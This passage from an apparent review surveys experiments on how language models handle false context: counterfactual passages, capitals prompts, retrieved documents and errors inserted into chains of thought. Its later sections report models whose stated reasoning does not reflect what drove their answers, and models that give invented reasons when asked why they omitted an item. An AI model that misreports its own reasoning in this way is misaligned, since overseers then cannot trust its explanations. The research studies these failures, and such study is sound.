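This explanation also doesn't account for the 5.5 points that models lost on MemoReason's extractive questions, which only required finding a stated fact. Length may matter, because a MemoReason document often contains dozens of names and numbers, and a model can pick the wrong one. A record has at most nine facts, all of which belong in the output.

The two experiments also differ in what the models already knew. MemoReason uses famous subjects, while Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts partly because models know them less well. When they asked the models to classify the records as factual, counterfactual or fictitious, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the three smallest were close to the 33% expected from guessing. A false date can't conflict with a memory the model doesn't have, and the name of a real Slovak village may be as unfamiliar to the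 model as an invented one. Still, the large models restated records almost equally well whether they had classified them as factual (4.94) or counterfactual (4.92). This suggests that disbelieving a record has little effect on how well a model restates it, although guessing that a record is false is weaker than knowing the true fact.

The scales may exaggerate the difference between the effects. A wrong name loses all the credit for a MemoReason question, but may take only one point out of five off a restated record's score. The large models' averages were also above 4.9, so there was little room for differences between conditions.

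Swapping the two experiments' materials would separate some of these explanations. Models could restate records about Apollo and Toyota, and answer questions about documents on Czech and Slovak villages, with factual, counterfactual and fictitious versions of each. MemoReason's fully fictitious documents don't conflict with what the models remember, and the counterfactual records mostly concern facts the models didn't know, so neither experiment measures how much a false document harms the reasoning of a model that knows the truth. Sun and colleagues come closer to measuring this, but without a fictitious version they can't tell how much of GPT-5.2's 31-point drop is due to unfamiliar content.

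## The same false claim in different wording, length and source

Swapping real names for invented ones changes what a text is about. An experimenter can also leave a false claim unchanged and vary only what surrounds it, such as the neighboring sentences, the phrasing of the question or the style of the passage. None of these changes makes the claim more or less true, but some shift a model's answers by more than 90 percentage points.

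### The capitals experiment on 31 models

Yu and colleagues found that larger models gave the memorized capital more often in their Poland–London prompts. GPT-2 and Pythia also gave it more often when the country's name was common in training data. The models adopted the false city less often when the city's name was common, so Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, replaced the right answer more often than Beijing did.

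In their September 2026 replication, Fouilhé and colleagues paired 218 countries with one another's capitals, which made 47,299 prompts, and added five other kinds of fact. The table shows how often, on average, the 31 models gave the memorized answer. The last column is the rank correlation between model size and each model's rate of memorized answers, where +1 means the rate always rose with size and 0 means size made no difference.

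| Fact asked for | Prompts | Memorized answer | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Country's official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |

The link with size held overall, but the rate of memorized answers didn't rise steadily. On capitals, it rose from about 3% of replies for the smallest Pythia model to 64% for Pythia-2.8B, the largest that Yu and colleagues tested, then fell to 34% for Pythia-6.9B and was 44% for Pythia-12B. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. It raised the rate of memorized capitals by 41 percentage points in Ministral-3 Instruct and lowered it by 10 in Qwen3. All the models read the same text without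 the formatting that assistants normally receive, so these figures may not describe the assistants in ordinary use.

The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-12B gave the memorized capital for 11% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 75% of those about the most common tenth. Part of this difference may arise because the model hadn't learned obscure capitals, but the rate also rises with frequency among the better-known countries.

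Frequency made no difference in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may have stored even rare capitals firmly. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorized capital in only about 1% of replies, whichever country the prompt named, so a frequency effect would have been almost impossible to detect.

### Why ignorance looks like context following

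Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts in a test. When it knows a fact, it keeps to it against a false statement with probability r. If it never finds the right answer by luck, then

share of memorized answers = k × r

A model that knows none of the facts has k = 0, so the product is zero whatever r is. The small models that couldn't name a single author unaided are in this position. A model that knows every fact but always defers to the context also scores zero.

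The same product can make the rate of memorized answers rise with model size. Suppose a small model can recall 20% of the authors and a large one 80%, and each gives the answer it can recall half the time when the context contradicts it. They will then give the memorized answer in 10% and 40% of cases. The large model appears four times as resistant to false statements, although both respond to them in the same way. The correlations in the table fit this account. They are highest for facts that small models often lack, such as authors and founders, and lowest for capitals and official languages, which most of the models can recall. Dividing each model's rate of memorized answers by its unaided recall would give an estimate of r, as would comparing models on facts they can all recall.

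### Filler, position and negation

Placing a paragraph on plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. When Fouilhé and colleagues moved the paragraph to the start of the prompt, so that the false sentence came directly before the question, the rate was 41%. Both prompts have the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference. The lower rate in the second prompt is also surprising, because one might expect a model to copy more readily from a sentence directly before the question.

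A negated version of the false sentence helps show the paragraph's effect. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model assigned a higher probability to the in-context city than to the real capital. The filler is the same biology paragraph, cut to about 128 tokens.

| Model | "is London" | "is not London" | "is London", then filler | "is not London", then filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
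| Pythia-160M | 96 | 97 | 93 | 94 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29 | 9 | 93 | 64 |
| Pythia-12B | 51 | 9 | 62 | 26 |

Pythia-160M favors London just as strongly when the claim in the prompt is negated (the capital is *not* London). The model seems to repeat whichever city it has read, so its 96% isn't evidence that it follows context. In Pythia-2.8B, the filler raises the rate for the negated sentence from 9% to 64%, even though London is the only answer that sentence rules out. The filler seems mainly to make the model repeat the city's name, so the rise from 29% to 93% is weak evidence that it makes the claim more persuasive. Any experiment with one-sentence claims could include a negated run with little extra work.

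The choice of filler also matters. Pythia-1.4B favored the in-context city for 47% of prompts without filler, 95% with the biology paragraph, and 34% with an equally long string of true statements about other countries' capitals. Neither filler contains information about the country in the question, so both might pass as neutral, but they moved the result in opposite directions. An experimenter who uses a single filler to control for length can't tell whether the result reflects the length or that particular filler.

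### The phrasing of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues also kept the false sentence fixed, left out the filler, and asked for the capital in five ways. One was the original question-and-answer format. In the other four, the model had to continue "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" or "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 0% of the time in the original format and 95% of the time after "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2% to 95%. The gap between the most and least favorable phrasing was 7 to 16 points in the GPT-2 models and up to 90 points in Pythia. The abstract gives an effect of up to 80 points, which matches an earlier test of Pythia alone, with and without filler. The 95-point gap for Qwen3-14B comes from the test on all 31 models.

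Fouilhé and colleagues don't claim to know which feature of the language is responsible. "Of course" may suggest that common knowledge should follow, while "I learned that" suggests that the user is reporting something they recently read. If so, the models are responding to a real difference in meaning, and the original format doesn't make clear which answer the user wants.

Using the same phrasing for the accurate and the false input doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that Qwen3-14B always answers correctly when the sentence in the prompt is true, so the phrasing affects only the run with the false sentence. H minus F is then 0 − 100 = −100 points with the original question and 95 − 100 = −5 points with "Of course". The first result suggests that the model depends entirely on its context and the second that it hardly uses it, even though the model, the facts and the false claims are the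 same.

### Fluent false passages

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that clumsy editing was part of the reason models in early experiments seemed to favor memorized answers over edited passages. In one of their examples, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produced a sentence saying that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The monument and the country both point to Washington, so a model that gives this answer may be using the context rather than ignoring it.

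To build more convincing passages, the experimenters first had a model answer a question from memory and write a paragraph supporting its answer. They then chose a different answer, usually another name of the same type, and had ChatGPT write a paragraph supporting it. An automatic checker removed any paragraph that didn't clearly support the answer it was written for. Finally, the experimenters dropped questions on which the model changed its answer after reading its own paragraph, since its memory of those facts wasn't firm.

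The eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama2-7B, readily gave the false answers in these passages, though they had often not done so with the edited ones. But when they received one passage that agreed with their memory and one that contradicted it, they tended to choose the one that agreed.

The written passages differ from the edited sentences in more than coherence. One says that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. It repeats the town's name, cites an official government website and places the royal palace in Néma. The repetition, the detail and the appeal to authority could each have made the false answer more likely.

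Fouilhé and colleagues later tested fluent passages much more widely, in 31 models. They replaced the bare false sentence with a passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. In-context answers became more common in every model, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. The largest rise was in Qwen3-Base-8B, from 39% to 97%. GPT-2 medium rose by only one point, but it already gave the in-context answer 94% of the time.

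Length can't explain such a uniform result, because unrelated prose lowered the rate in many of the same models. Repetition could explain it. A passage that elaborates on a claim will usually restate it, and in a separate test on Pythia, stating the false capital twice raised the in-context rate to between 85% and 97% at every model size. Comparing the passage with the bare sentence repeated to the same length would show how much coherence adds.

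### Passages written by a model and passages from a search

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models a fluent generated passage alongside one from a search engine, and found a strong bias toward the generated text. They used questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and kept only those for which exactly one of the two passages led the model to the correct answer. They also randomized the order of the passages and kept the average difference in length below 3%.

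The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions items that each model answered correctly with both passages in the prompt.

| Model | Only the generated passage led to the correct answer | Only the retrieved passage led to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 90.2 | 18.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 70.8 | 21.5 |

Each model had answered all the questions in the last column correctly from the retrieved passage alone. When GPT-4 also received a wrong passage that it had written itself, it got more than four fifths of them wrong.

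Tan and colleagues found that models still preferred generated passages when another model had written them, and when the passage contradicted the answer the reading model gave without a passage. They tested these cases because a model writes such a passage from memory, so the passage tends to support the answer the model would have given anyway, which could have explained the preference. Models usually favored their own passages most.

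They attribute the preference to two other properties of the text. Generated passages share more wording with the question, and they are complete, whereas the search system cuts Wikipedia articles into pieces of about 100 words, which can end mid-thought. If that is right, the models weren't responding to authorship itself, and a short, complete paragraph written by a person using the question's words might do as well as a generated one.

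These results come from models that are several generations old, but they still matter for designing experiments because they show how a comparison can go wrong when one input comes from a database and the other from a model. Even when the two inputs are matched for length, they can differ in how complete they are and how close they are to the question.

### Real documents that correct a wrong memory

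In most of these experiments, the model is right and the text is wrong. But search systems are often used because the model's knowledge is missing or out of date. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested that situation in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. For example, a model answered malaria when asked what disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, but the accompanying passage, an ordinary biographical text, says cholera.

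Kortukov and colleagues asked models questions from six datasets without any document, and kept only the questions where the model's answer was wrong and the document contradicted it. Then they asked those questions again with the document in the prompt. Llama2-7B gave the correct answer 77.0% of the time, kept its original wrong answer 1.6% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time. Across the datasets and three main models, the models kept their original wrong answer between 0.1% and 6.2% of the time. Kortukov and colleagues contrast this with the higher rates that Longpre and colleagues found with edited passages, and conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem.

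The difference may come from how the questions were selected rather than from the use of real documents. By keeping only wrong answers, the procedure selects facts that the model hasn't learned, and many of the wrong answers are probably guesses. Longpre and colleagues didn't select for wrong answers. Wu and colleagues found that models adopt a passage's answer more readily when they have little confidence in their own, so a model should abandon "malaria" more readily than a fact it has learned well. A fair comparison would match the two sets of questions on the model's confidence before it is given a passage.

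Models more often keep a wrong answer when it appears somewhere in the document. For example, one passage says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model that had answered "Beyoncé" without the passage gave the same answer with it. For Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases. Kortukov and colleagues call this *parametric bias*. In their view, a wrong answer in the model's memory interferes with its reading of a document that contains the same words.

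To test this, they masked the wrong answer in the document. This lowered the retention rate by at most 1.8 points, and accuracy usually fell slightly as well. They then added the model's wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". For Llama2-7B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the retention rate rose from 0.4% to 12.0%.

The second result is large, but it lacks a control. The model might sometimes answer with any plausible name placed just before the question, even one it had not produced before. Adding a different wrong name of the same type would show how often this happens, and only the excess over that rate would count as an effect of memory.

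### Claims and evidence from the web

Documents from the web are often less clear than those in question-answering datasets. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and searched the web for evidence on each. Their dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Two people judged whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. About half of the automatically retrieved evidence had no clear position on the claim or didn't settle it, and the usual artificial datasets leave out such evidence.

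They compared DRUID with two such datasets. CounterFact pairs one-sentence facts with false versions, much like the capitals prompts, and ConflictQA contains the passages by Xie and colleagues. For each dataset, models labelled claims "True", "False" or "None", first without evidence and then with it.

To measure the effect of the evidence, they compared each label's probability before and after, as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

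(new − old) / (1 − old) if the probability rises

(new − old) / old if it falls

The score is the average over the three labels, where changes in the direction the evidence supports count as positive. Suppose the evidence refutes a claim. The probability of "False" rises from 40% to 70%, which is half of the possible rise. "True" drops from 50% to 20%, which is 0.6 of the possible fall, and "None" stays at 10%. The score is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0) / 3, or about 0.37. A negative score means the probabilities moved against the evidence.

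Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B responded much more strongly to supporting evidence in the artificial datasets than in DRUID. Refuting evidence often produced negative scores in the artificial datasets, but this was uncommon in DRUID. The artificial texts therefore exaggerated both how much the models followed supporting evidence and how much they resisted refuting evidence.

Supporting evidence in DRUID contradicted Llama's unaided answer 58% of the time, compared with 97% in CounterFact. Hagström and colleagues also describe such conflicts with memory as rare in retrieved data, which doesn't quite match the 58% figure.

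DRUID also casts doubt on word overlap as an explanation for the preference found by Tan and colleagues. In ConflictQA, Llama made more use of supporting evidence that shared more words with the claim, whereas in DRUID the overlap had little bearing on the result. However, the DRUID tests presented one piece of evidence at a time, and overlap might matter more when a model has to choose between two passages. The models did respond more to refuting evidence from fact-checking sites. These pages tend to address the claim directly and confidently, and they often state a verdict, so it isn't clear which feature mattered.

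### CUB: accurate, conflicting and irrelevant contexts

The CUB benchmark includes both artificial and natural texts. Hagström and colleagues tested nine models on CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID, with three kinds of context. A *gold* context is relevant and agrees with the model's memory. A *conflicting* context is relevant but contradicts the model's memory or the correct answer. An *irrelevant* context is unrelated to the question. In that case, the model scores a point if it gives the same answer as it did without context.

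The experimenters built the CounterFact sentences from facts that Pythia-6.9B had memorized. For Natural Questions, they replaced the answer in a Wikipedia passage and used another paragraph from the same page as the irrelevant context. DRUID's evidence needed no editing. The table shows how often seven of the nine models gave the answer that a conflicting context supports.

| Model | CounterFact (one false sentence) | Natural Questions (edited passage) | DRUID (evidence from the web) |
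|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4% | 37.6% | 7.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 56.5% | 43.9% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 65.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 25.9% | 65.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.6% | 66.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | 4.9% | 59.9% | 43.2% |
| Command A (111B) | 100.0% | 62.7% | 57.3% |

Whether artificial corruptions overstate context use depends on the model. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL almost always follows its context and Qwen2.5-32B Instruct almost never does, but on Natural Questions and DRUID the Qwen model follows its context more often than GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all nine models, the rate of following the context is 54% on CounterFact, 56% on Natural Questions and 33% on DRUID.

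The DRUID average is low partly because of how context use is scored. Many of the dataset's conflicting contexts provide insufficient evidence, so the expected answer is "None". A model that answers "False" because the claim is false gets no credit for using the context. GPT-2 XL followed only 7.3% of the conflicting DRUID contexts, but it gave the fact-checkers' verdict on 69.0% of the same items. Its low score reflects how rarely it answers "None" more than it reflects resistance to evidence.

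On CounterFact, Command A adopted every false sentence, but it also abandoned its own answer on 96% of items when the sentence was an unrelated fact. If a test includes only relevant contexts, a model that lets any sentence change its answer will appear to follow context perfectly.

Hagström and colleagues also tried seven techniques for changing how models use context, including better prompts, further training, changes to how the model picks each word, and adjustments to individual attention heads, the components that move information between words. None worked best on all three kinds of context. In Pythia-6.9B, suppressing heads that promote answers from memory raised how often the model used conflicting CounterFact sentences from 56.5% to 89.7%. But it also lowered how often the model kept its answer when given an irrelevant sentence, from 91.5% to 62.4%.

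Several techniques brought models to 100% on conflicting CounterFact sentences without similar gains on the other datasets, and the benchmark's main conclusion is that simple artificial data inflate such improvements. Differences between the prompts may explain part of this gap. The standard prompts for Natural Questions and DRUID included instructions and worked examples, while those for CounterFact had little or nothing besides the fact and the sentence to complete. A better prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-32B Instruct from 4.9% to 95.3% on CounterFact, a change about as large as the one Fouilhé and colleagues produced with "Of course". Searching for a better prompt did not improve this model's results on the edited Natural Questions passages.

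In another technique, the model first classifies the context as relevant or irrelevant. The three Qwen Instruct models labeled 75% to 89% of the false CounterFact sentences irrelevant, although each sentence was about the right subject. In their explanations, they often corrected the false claim and then rejected the sentence as off topic. They did this much less with the edited Wikipedia passages, perhaps because a full paragraph looks more trustworthy. The models have also probably learned the facts in CounterFact, which makes errors in them easier to recognize.

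### What natural errors cost in control

When experimenters corrupt an accurate text, they know exactly what changed. A naturally occurring document has no matching accurate version, so H minus F, which is a paired difference, can't be computed. If a model follows one web page and not another, the pages may differ in length, age, tone and subject, and the questions may differ in difficulty. The DRUID paper acknowledges that its correlations can suggest causes but can't establish them.

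Natural texts are also harder to label. In CUB, 244 of the "irrelevant" Wikipedia paragraphs, about 14% of the total, each led at least five of the nine models to switch to the correct answer. Some of those paragraphs probably contained the answer. One consisted only of the heading "Scythe", and the question was what weapon the grim reaper carries.

Researchers still commonly use artificial conflicts, partly for these reasons. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, constructs counterfactual passages to train models for questions that combine several facts.

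The two approaches can be combined. The masking and insertion tests by Kortukov and colleagues make small, known changes to real documents, so each original can be compared with its edited version. An experimenter could also start from a web document that contains a false claim, correct that claim and leave the rest unchanged. The error and its context would then be natural, and the two versions would differ only in the corrected words.

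## Errors inserted into a model's own reasoning

A model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, is also part of its context, so an experimenter can falsify a step in it much as they would falsify a passage. The experimenter keeps the question the same, alters a step, and lets the model continue from there to an answer. They then compare this run with the unaltered one.

The false text comes in the middle of the model's reasoning, and the model can correct it later. This makes a right answer harder to interpret than in the experiments with passages.

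### The first edits to a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced this design in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a 175-billion-parameter assistant reason through questions from eight multiple-choice tests, usually in three to six sentences. They then cut the reasoning off partway, put a mistake into one sentence, reworded the beginning, or replaced all of it with rows of dots.

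In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer. A model that followed the mistake and then picked the closest option would therefore have got the question right. The test works best when the result of the mistake, here 6%, is an answer the model can give.

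When a mistake was inserted into its reasoning, the model changed its answer about 52% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but only 7% of the time on the easier of two school science tests, averaged over where the mistake was placed. It could already answer 96% of those science questions without any reasoning, so it rarely needed the steps. The 52% probably overstates how much the model relied on its reasoning on AQuA. The model wrote new reasoning after each mistake, and it got only 43% of the AQuA questions right to begin with, so some answers would have changed if it had been rerun without a mistake.

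Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more text to process. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy either. Larger models seemed to rely less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

### Seven edits at five points

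Current reasoning models write far longer chains of thought, with frequent checks and changes of direction. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They stopped each model's reasoning 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, made one of seven edits, and sampled eight continuations each time, for a total of about 1.5 million.

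In one problem, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times N. So 500 + N = 9N − 12, and N is 64. The invented fact was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number formed by writing a 5 in front of it. One model replied that this was "not quite right" and returned to the wording of the problem.

A model counts as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations end in the right answer. The table gives the percentage of robust problems, averaged over the nine models, for the earliest and latest edits. The last column shows the median change in reasoning length, excluding the inserted text.

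| Edit | Robust, edit at 10% | Robust, edit at 90% | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step written by another model | 96.0 | 98.5 | +6% |
| False step | 95.3 | 98.1 | +16% |
| Invented mathematical fact | 96.1 | 98.1 | +20% |
| Random characters scattered through one step | 93.0 | 96.7 | +18% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | 90.7 | 92.3 | +158% |
| Opening of reasoning on an unrelated topic | 86.2 | 93.5 | +35% |
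| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | 86.5 | 96.3 | −37% |

The first row is the most useful control for the next two. The same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the correct steps, the false steps and the invented facts, so all three interrupt the reasoning with text that the reasoning model did not write. Compared with the correct step, the false step lowered the score by less than one point, and the invented fact did not lower it.

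The other edits serve as controls. Random characters make a step unreadable, to test how much the model needed its content. Wikipedia text is fluent but irrelevant, so it measures the effect of an interruption. The unrelated opening is also irrelevant but is written like a chain of thought, for example "Okay, so I need to" followed by another topic. Each did more damage on average than a false statement about the problem. The unrelated opening was especially harmful to EXAONE-Deep-32B, which stayed robust on only 48.7% of problems after the earliest edit.

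Model size mattered mainly for the smallest model. When an invented fact was inserted early in the reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill-Qwen was robust on 82.9% of problems, while the 7-, 14- and 32-billion versions all scored between 98% and 99%. But the smallest model scored only 85.1% when the inserted step was correct, so the falsehood of the invented fact explains little of its failure rate. The experimenters had chosen problems that the model had solved once, and it would probably have failed some of them on a second attempt even without an insertion. Having it continue from the same point with no edit would measure how often this happens.

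Early edits usually did more harm than late ones, perhaps because the model had written less of the solution by then. QwQ-32B was an exception. With Wikipedia text, its robustness fell from 84.7% for the earliest edit to 76.5% for the latest.

Two features of the experiment may hide some of the harm from false statements. A problem on which the model drops from eight correct continuations to five still counts as fully robust. Some of the "false" steps may also be true, because the model told to write errors didn't always do so. For the two-digit problem, the step that von Recum and colleagues print correctly states that the new number equals both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original.

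The effect on length was clearer. After a false step or an invented fact, the typical model wrote 16% to 20% more than in its original reasoning, compared with 6% more after a correct step. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus skews the averages because it wrote more than four times its original length after every edit, including the correct step. Something about restarting that model probably lengthened its reasoning, regardless of the edit's content.

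### Why a correct paraphrase did more harm than a false step

A paraphrase should change the wording but not the content. If it lowers accuracy as much as a false step does, the loss may come from unfamiliar wording. In this experiment, the paraphrase did more harm than the invented fact. With the earliest edit, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was robust on 81.3% of problems after a paraphrase and 99.0% after an invented fact.

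Content lost in paraphrasing explains at most part of the drop in performance. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals. Even if the other seven all caused failures, they would account for less than half of the 14-billion-parameter model's drop.

Von Recum and colleagues suggest instead that paraphrasing does harm by removing expressions of doubt. In ordinary reasoning, about 15% of sentences question what came before, often beginning with "Wait". The paraphrases reduced this to 7%, and the models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 8% of their sentences. They also stopped sooner. A model that checks its work less often will presumably miss more errors, including its own. This may be why rewording was harmless in 2023, when a chain of thought was a few sentences of plain explanation with few doubts to remove. Adding the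 doubts back to the paraphrases would test this explanation.

The paraphrase rewrites everything up to the chosen point, while the other edits change a single step, so it isn't a well-matched control for the false step. Paraphrasing one step would be fairer. But the amount of rewriting can't fully explain the harm from paraphrasing, since the late paraphrases covered nine times as much text as the early ones and did less harm. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B were robust on 99% of problems even with the early paraphrase, so dependence on style varies between models.

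### Noticing an error or never relying on it

When a model gives the right answer after a false step, it may have noticed the error and corrected it. It may also never have relied on the step. Suppose that a model uses the step in a share u of cases and catches the error in a share c of those, that every uncaught error leads to a wrong answer, and that the model otherwise gets everything right. Then

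accuracy after the false step = (1 − u) + u × c

An accuracy of 95% fits equally well with a model that always uses the step and catches 95% of the errors (u = 1, c = 0.95) and a model that ignores the step 95% of the time and never catches an error (u = 0.05, c = 0). These two possibilities have opposite implications for whether one can understand a model by reading its reasoning.

The formula also assumes that the inserted error would change the final answer if carried through. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a manual check that this was true of every inserted error. Without that check, some apparent recoveries would be harmless mistakes. The paper also separates recoveries in which the model identifies the error from those in which it reaches the right answer without mentioning the error.

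Expressions of doubt are the most direct sign that a model has detected a problem. Von Recum and colleagues found that these expressions became much more common after irrelevant or false text and returned to normal within about five sentences. But doubt doesn't always mean that the model has found an error. After one correct step written by another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct". Doubt was only slightly more common in continuations that reached the right answer than in those that didn't.

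To test whether expressing doubt helps, the experimenters added the word "Wait" after each edit, this time on logic problems. Robustness rose by 20.5 points for early edits that began an unrelated topic, but by only about one point for false steps and invented facts. The word seems mainly to help models return to the right topic. However, the larger models had little room to improve on false steps.

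Extra length is weaker evidence, because inserting Wikipedia text lengthened the reasoning far more, even though that text contained no error to correct. Still, a model that ignored a false step should write about as much as it would after a correct one, so the additional 10 to 14 percentage points suggest that the models responded to the falsehood.

An answer that changes to the lure, as in the Huhulian example, is the clearest evidence that the model used the false step. Von Recum and colleagues score only whether the final answer is right, so a wrong answer could mean that the model followed the false step or that its reasoning went wrong in some other way.

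#### Silent corrections

A model that expresses no doubt about an error may still have detected it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models. In one case, the reasoning carried the mistake through to $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models did this in 55% to 78% of cases and explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made explicit corrections more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on a harder set.

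Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally. The models might instead ignore the reasoning and solve the problem again when they write the answer. To test this, the experimenters hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning, and the models still gave some correct answers. They could not have solved the problem again from the hidden question, but a chain of thought often repeats the problem's numbers, and a model could start again from those. Problems newly written for the test gave the same pattern, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

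Models rarely repair natural errors in this way. Without edits, R1-8B's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the GSM8K questions, and its final answer was right on only about a ninth of those. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports no silent corrections in unedited reasoning, except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. Natural errors cluster on problems that are hard for the model, while inserted errors mostly fall on problems it can solve, so high recovery rates after inserted errors are weak evidence of how often a model will catch its own.

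A model's activations may contain traces of an error that the model doesn't mention, and activation patching on the same items could help locate them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal values whether its reasoning was correct. It reached a ROC-AUC of 95, where 50 is chance, while a classifier given only the text reached 59. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when wrong and 4.87 when right. The classifier might partly be detecting how hard the problem is rather than a particular mistake.

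#### An answer formed before the reasoning

A model can follow reasoning it is given even when it doesn't need reasoning to answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes/no questions and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 20% of the answers. On one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, they could predict a model's answer almost perfectly from its internal values before it wrote any reasoning. Yet when they supplied reasoning that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on that task.

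An unchanged answer after deletion therefore doesn't show that false reasoning would be harmless. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) still uses the three-dots edit as one measure of whether stated reasoning reflects the model's computation. This edit tests whether the model needed the text, a narrower question than whether the text can affect the answer.

### Adding a reason to avoid an answer

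In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this ambiguity by inserting text that calls for one specific, visible change. They asked three models 50 questions, each with an item that almost always appeared in the answer. For example, when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models almost always included Einstein. They then began the model's reasoning with a decision to leave that item out. The "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and the "plausible" version gave a reason such as pseudoscientific groups having co-opted Einstein's name.

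The experimenters sampled 100 answers per question, model and condition, or 45,000 in total. They also asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the item. The table shows how often the item appeared and how often the models gave the inserted reason as their own when asked.

| Model | Item listed: no insertion | Item listed: extreme | Item listed: plausible | Reason admitted: extreme | Reason admitted: plausible |
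|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Chance can't explain drops of 56 to 93 points from such stable baselines, so the inserted text changed the answers. The results probably differ from those in mathematics because a list of great scientists has no single correct version, which leaves the model nothing to check the insertion against. The insertion is also closer to an instruction than to a false claim. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning can change an answer, but it doesn't measure how readily a model accepts a false fact.

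When asked to explain the omission, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The reported admission rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues say the follow-up question was for answers that left the item out, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, one for every answer with an insertion. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of its plausible cases, so those answers had no omission to explain. If none of them counted as admissions, the rate among the remaining answers would be about 63% (35.3 / 56.4) instead of 35.3%. The same correction would raise the rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%.

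### Removing errors the model made itself

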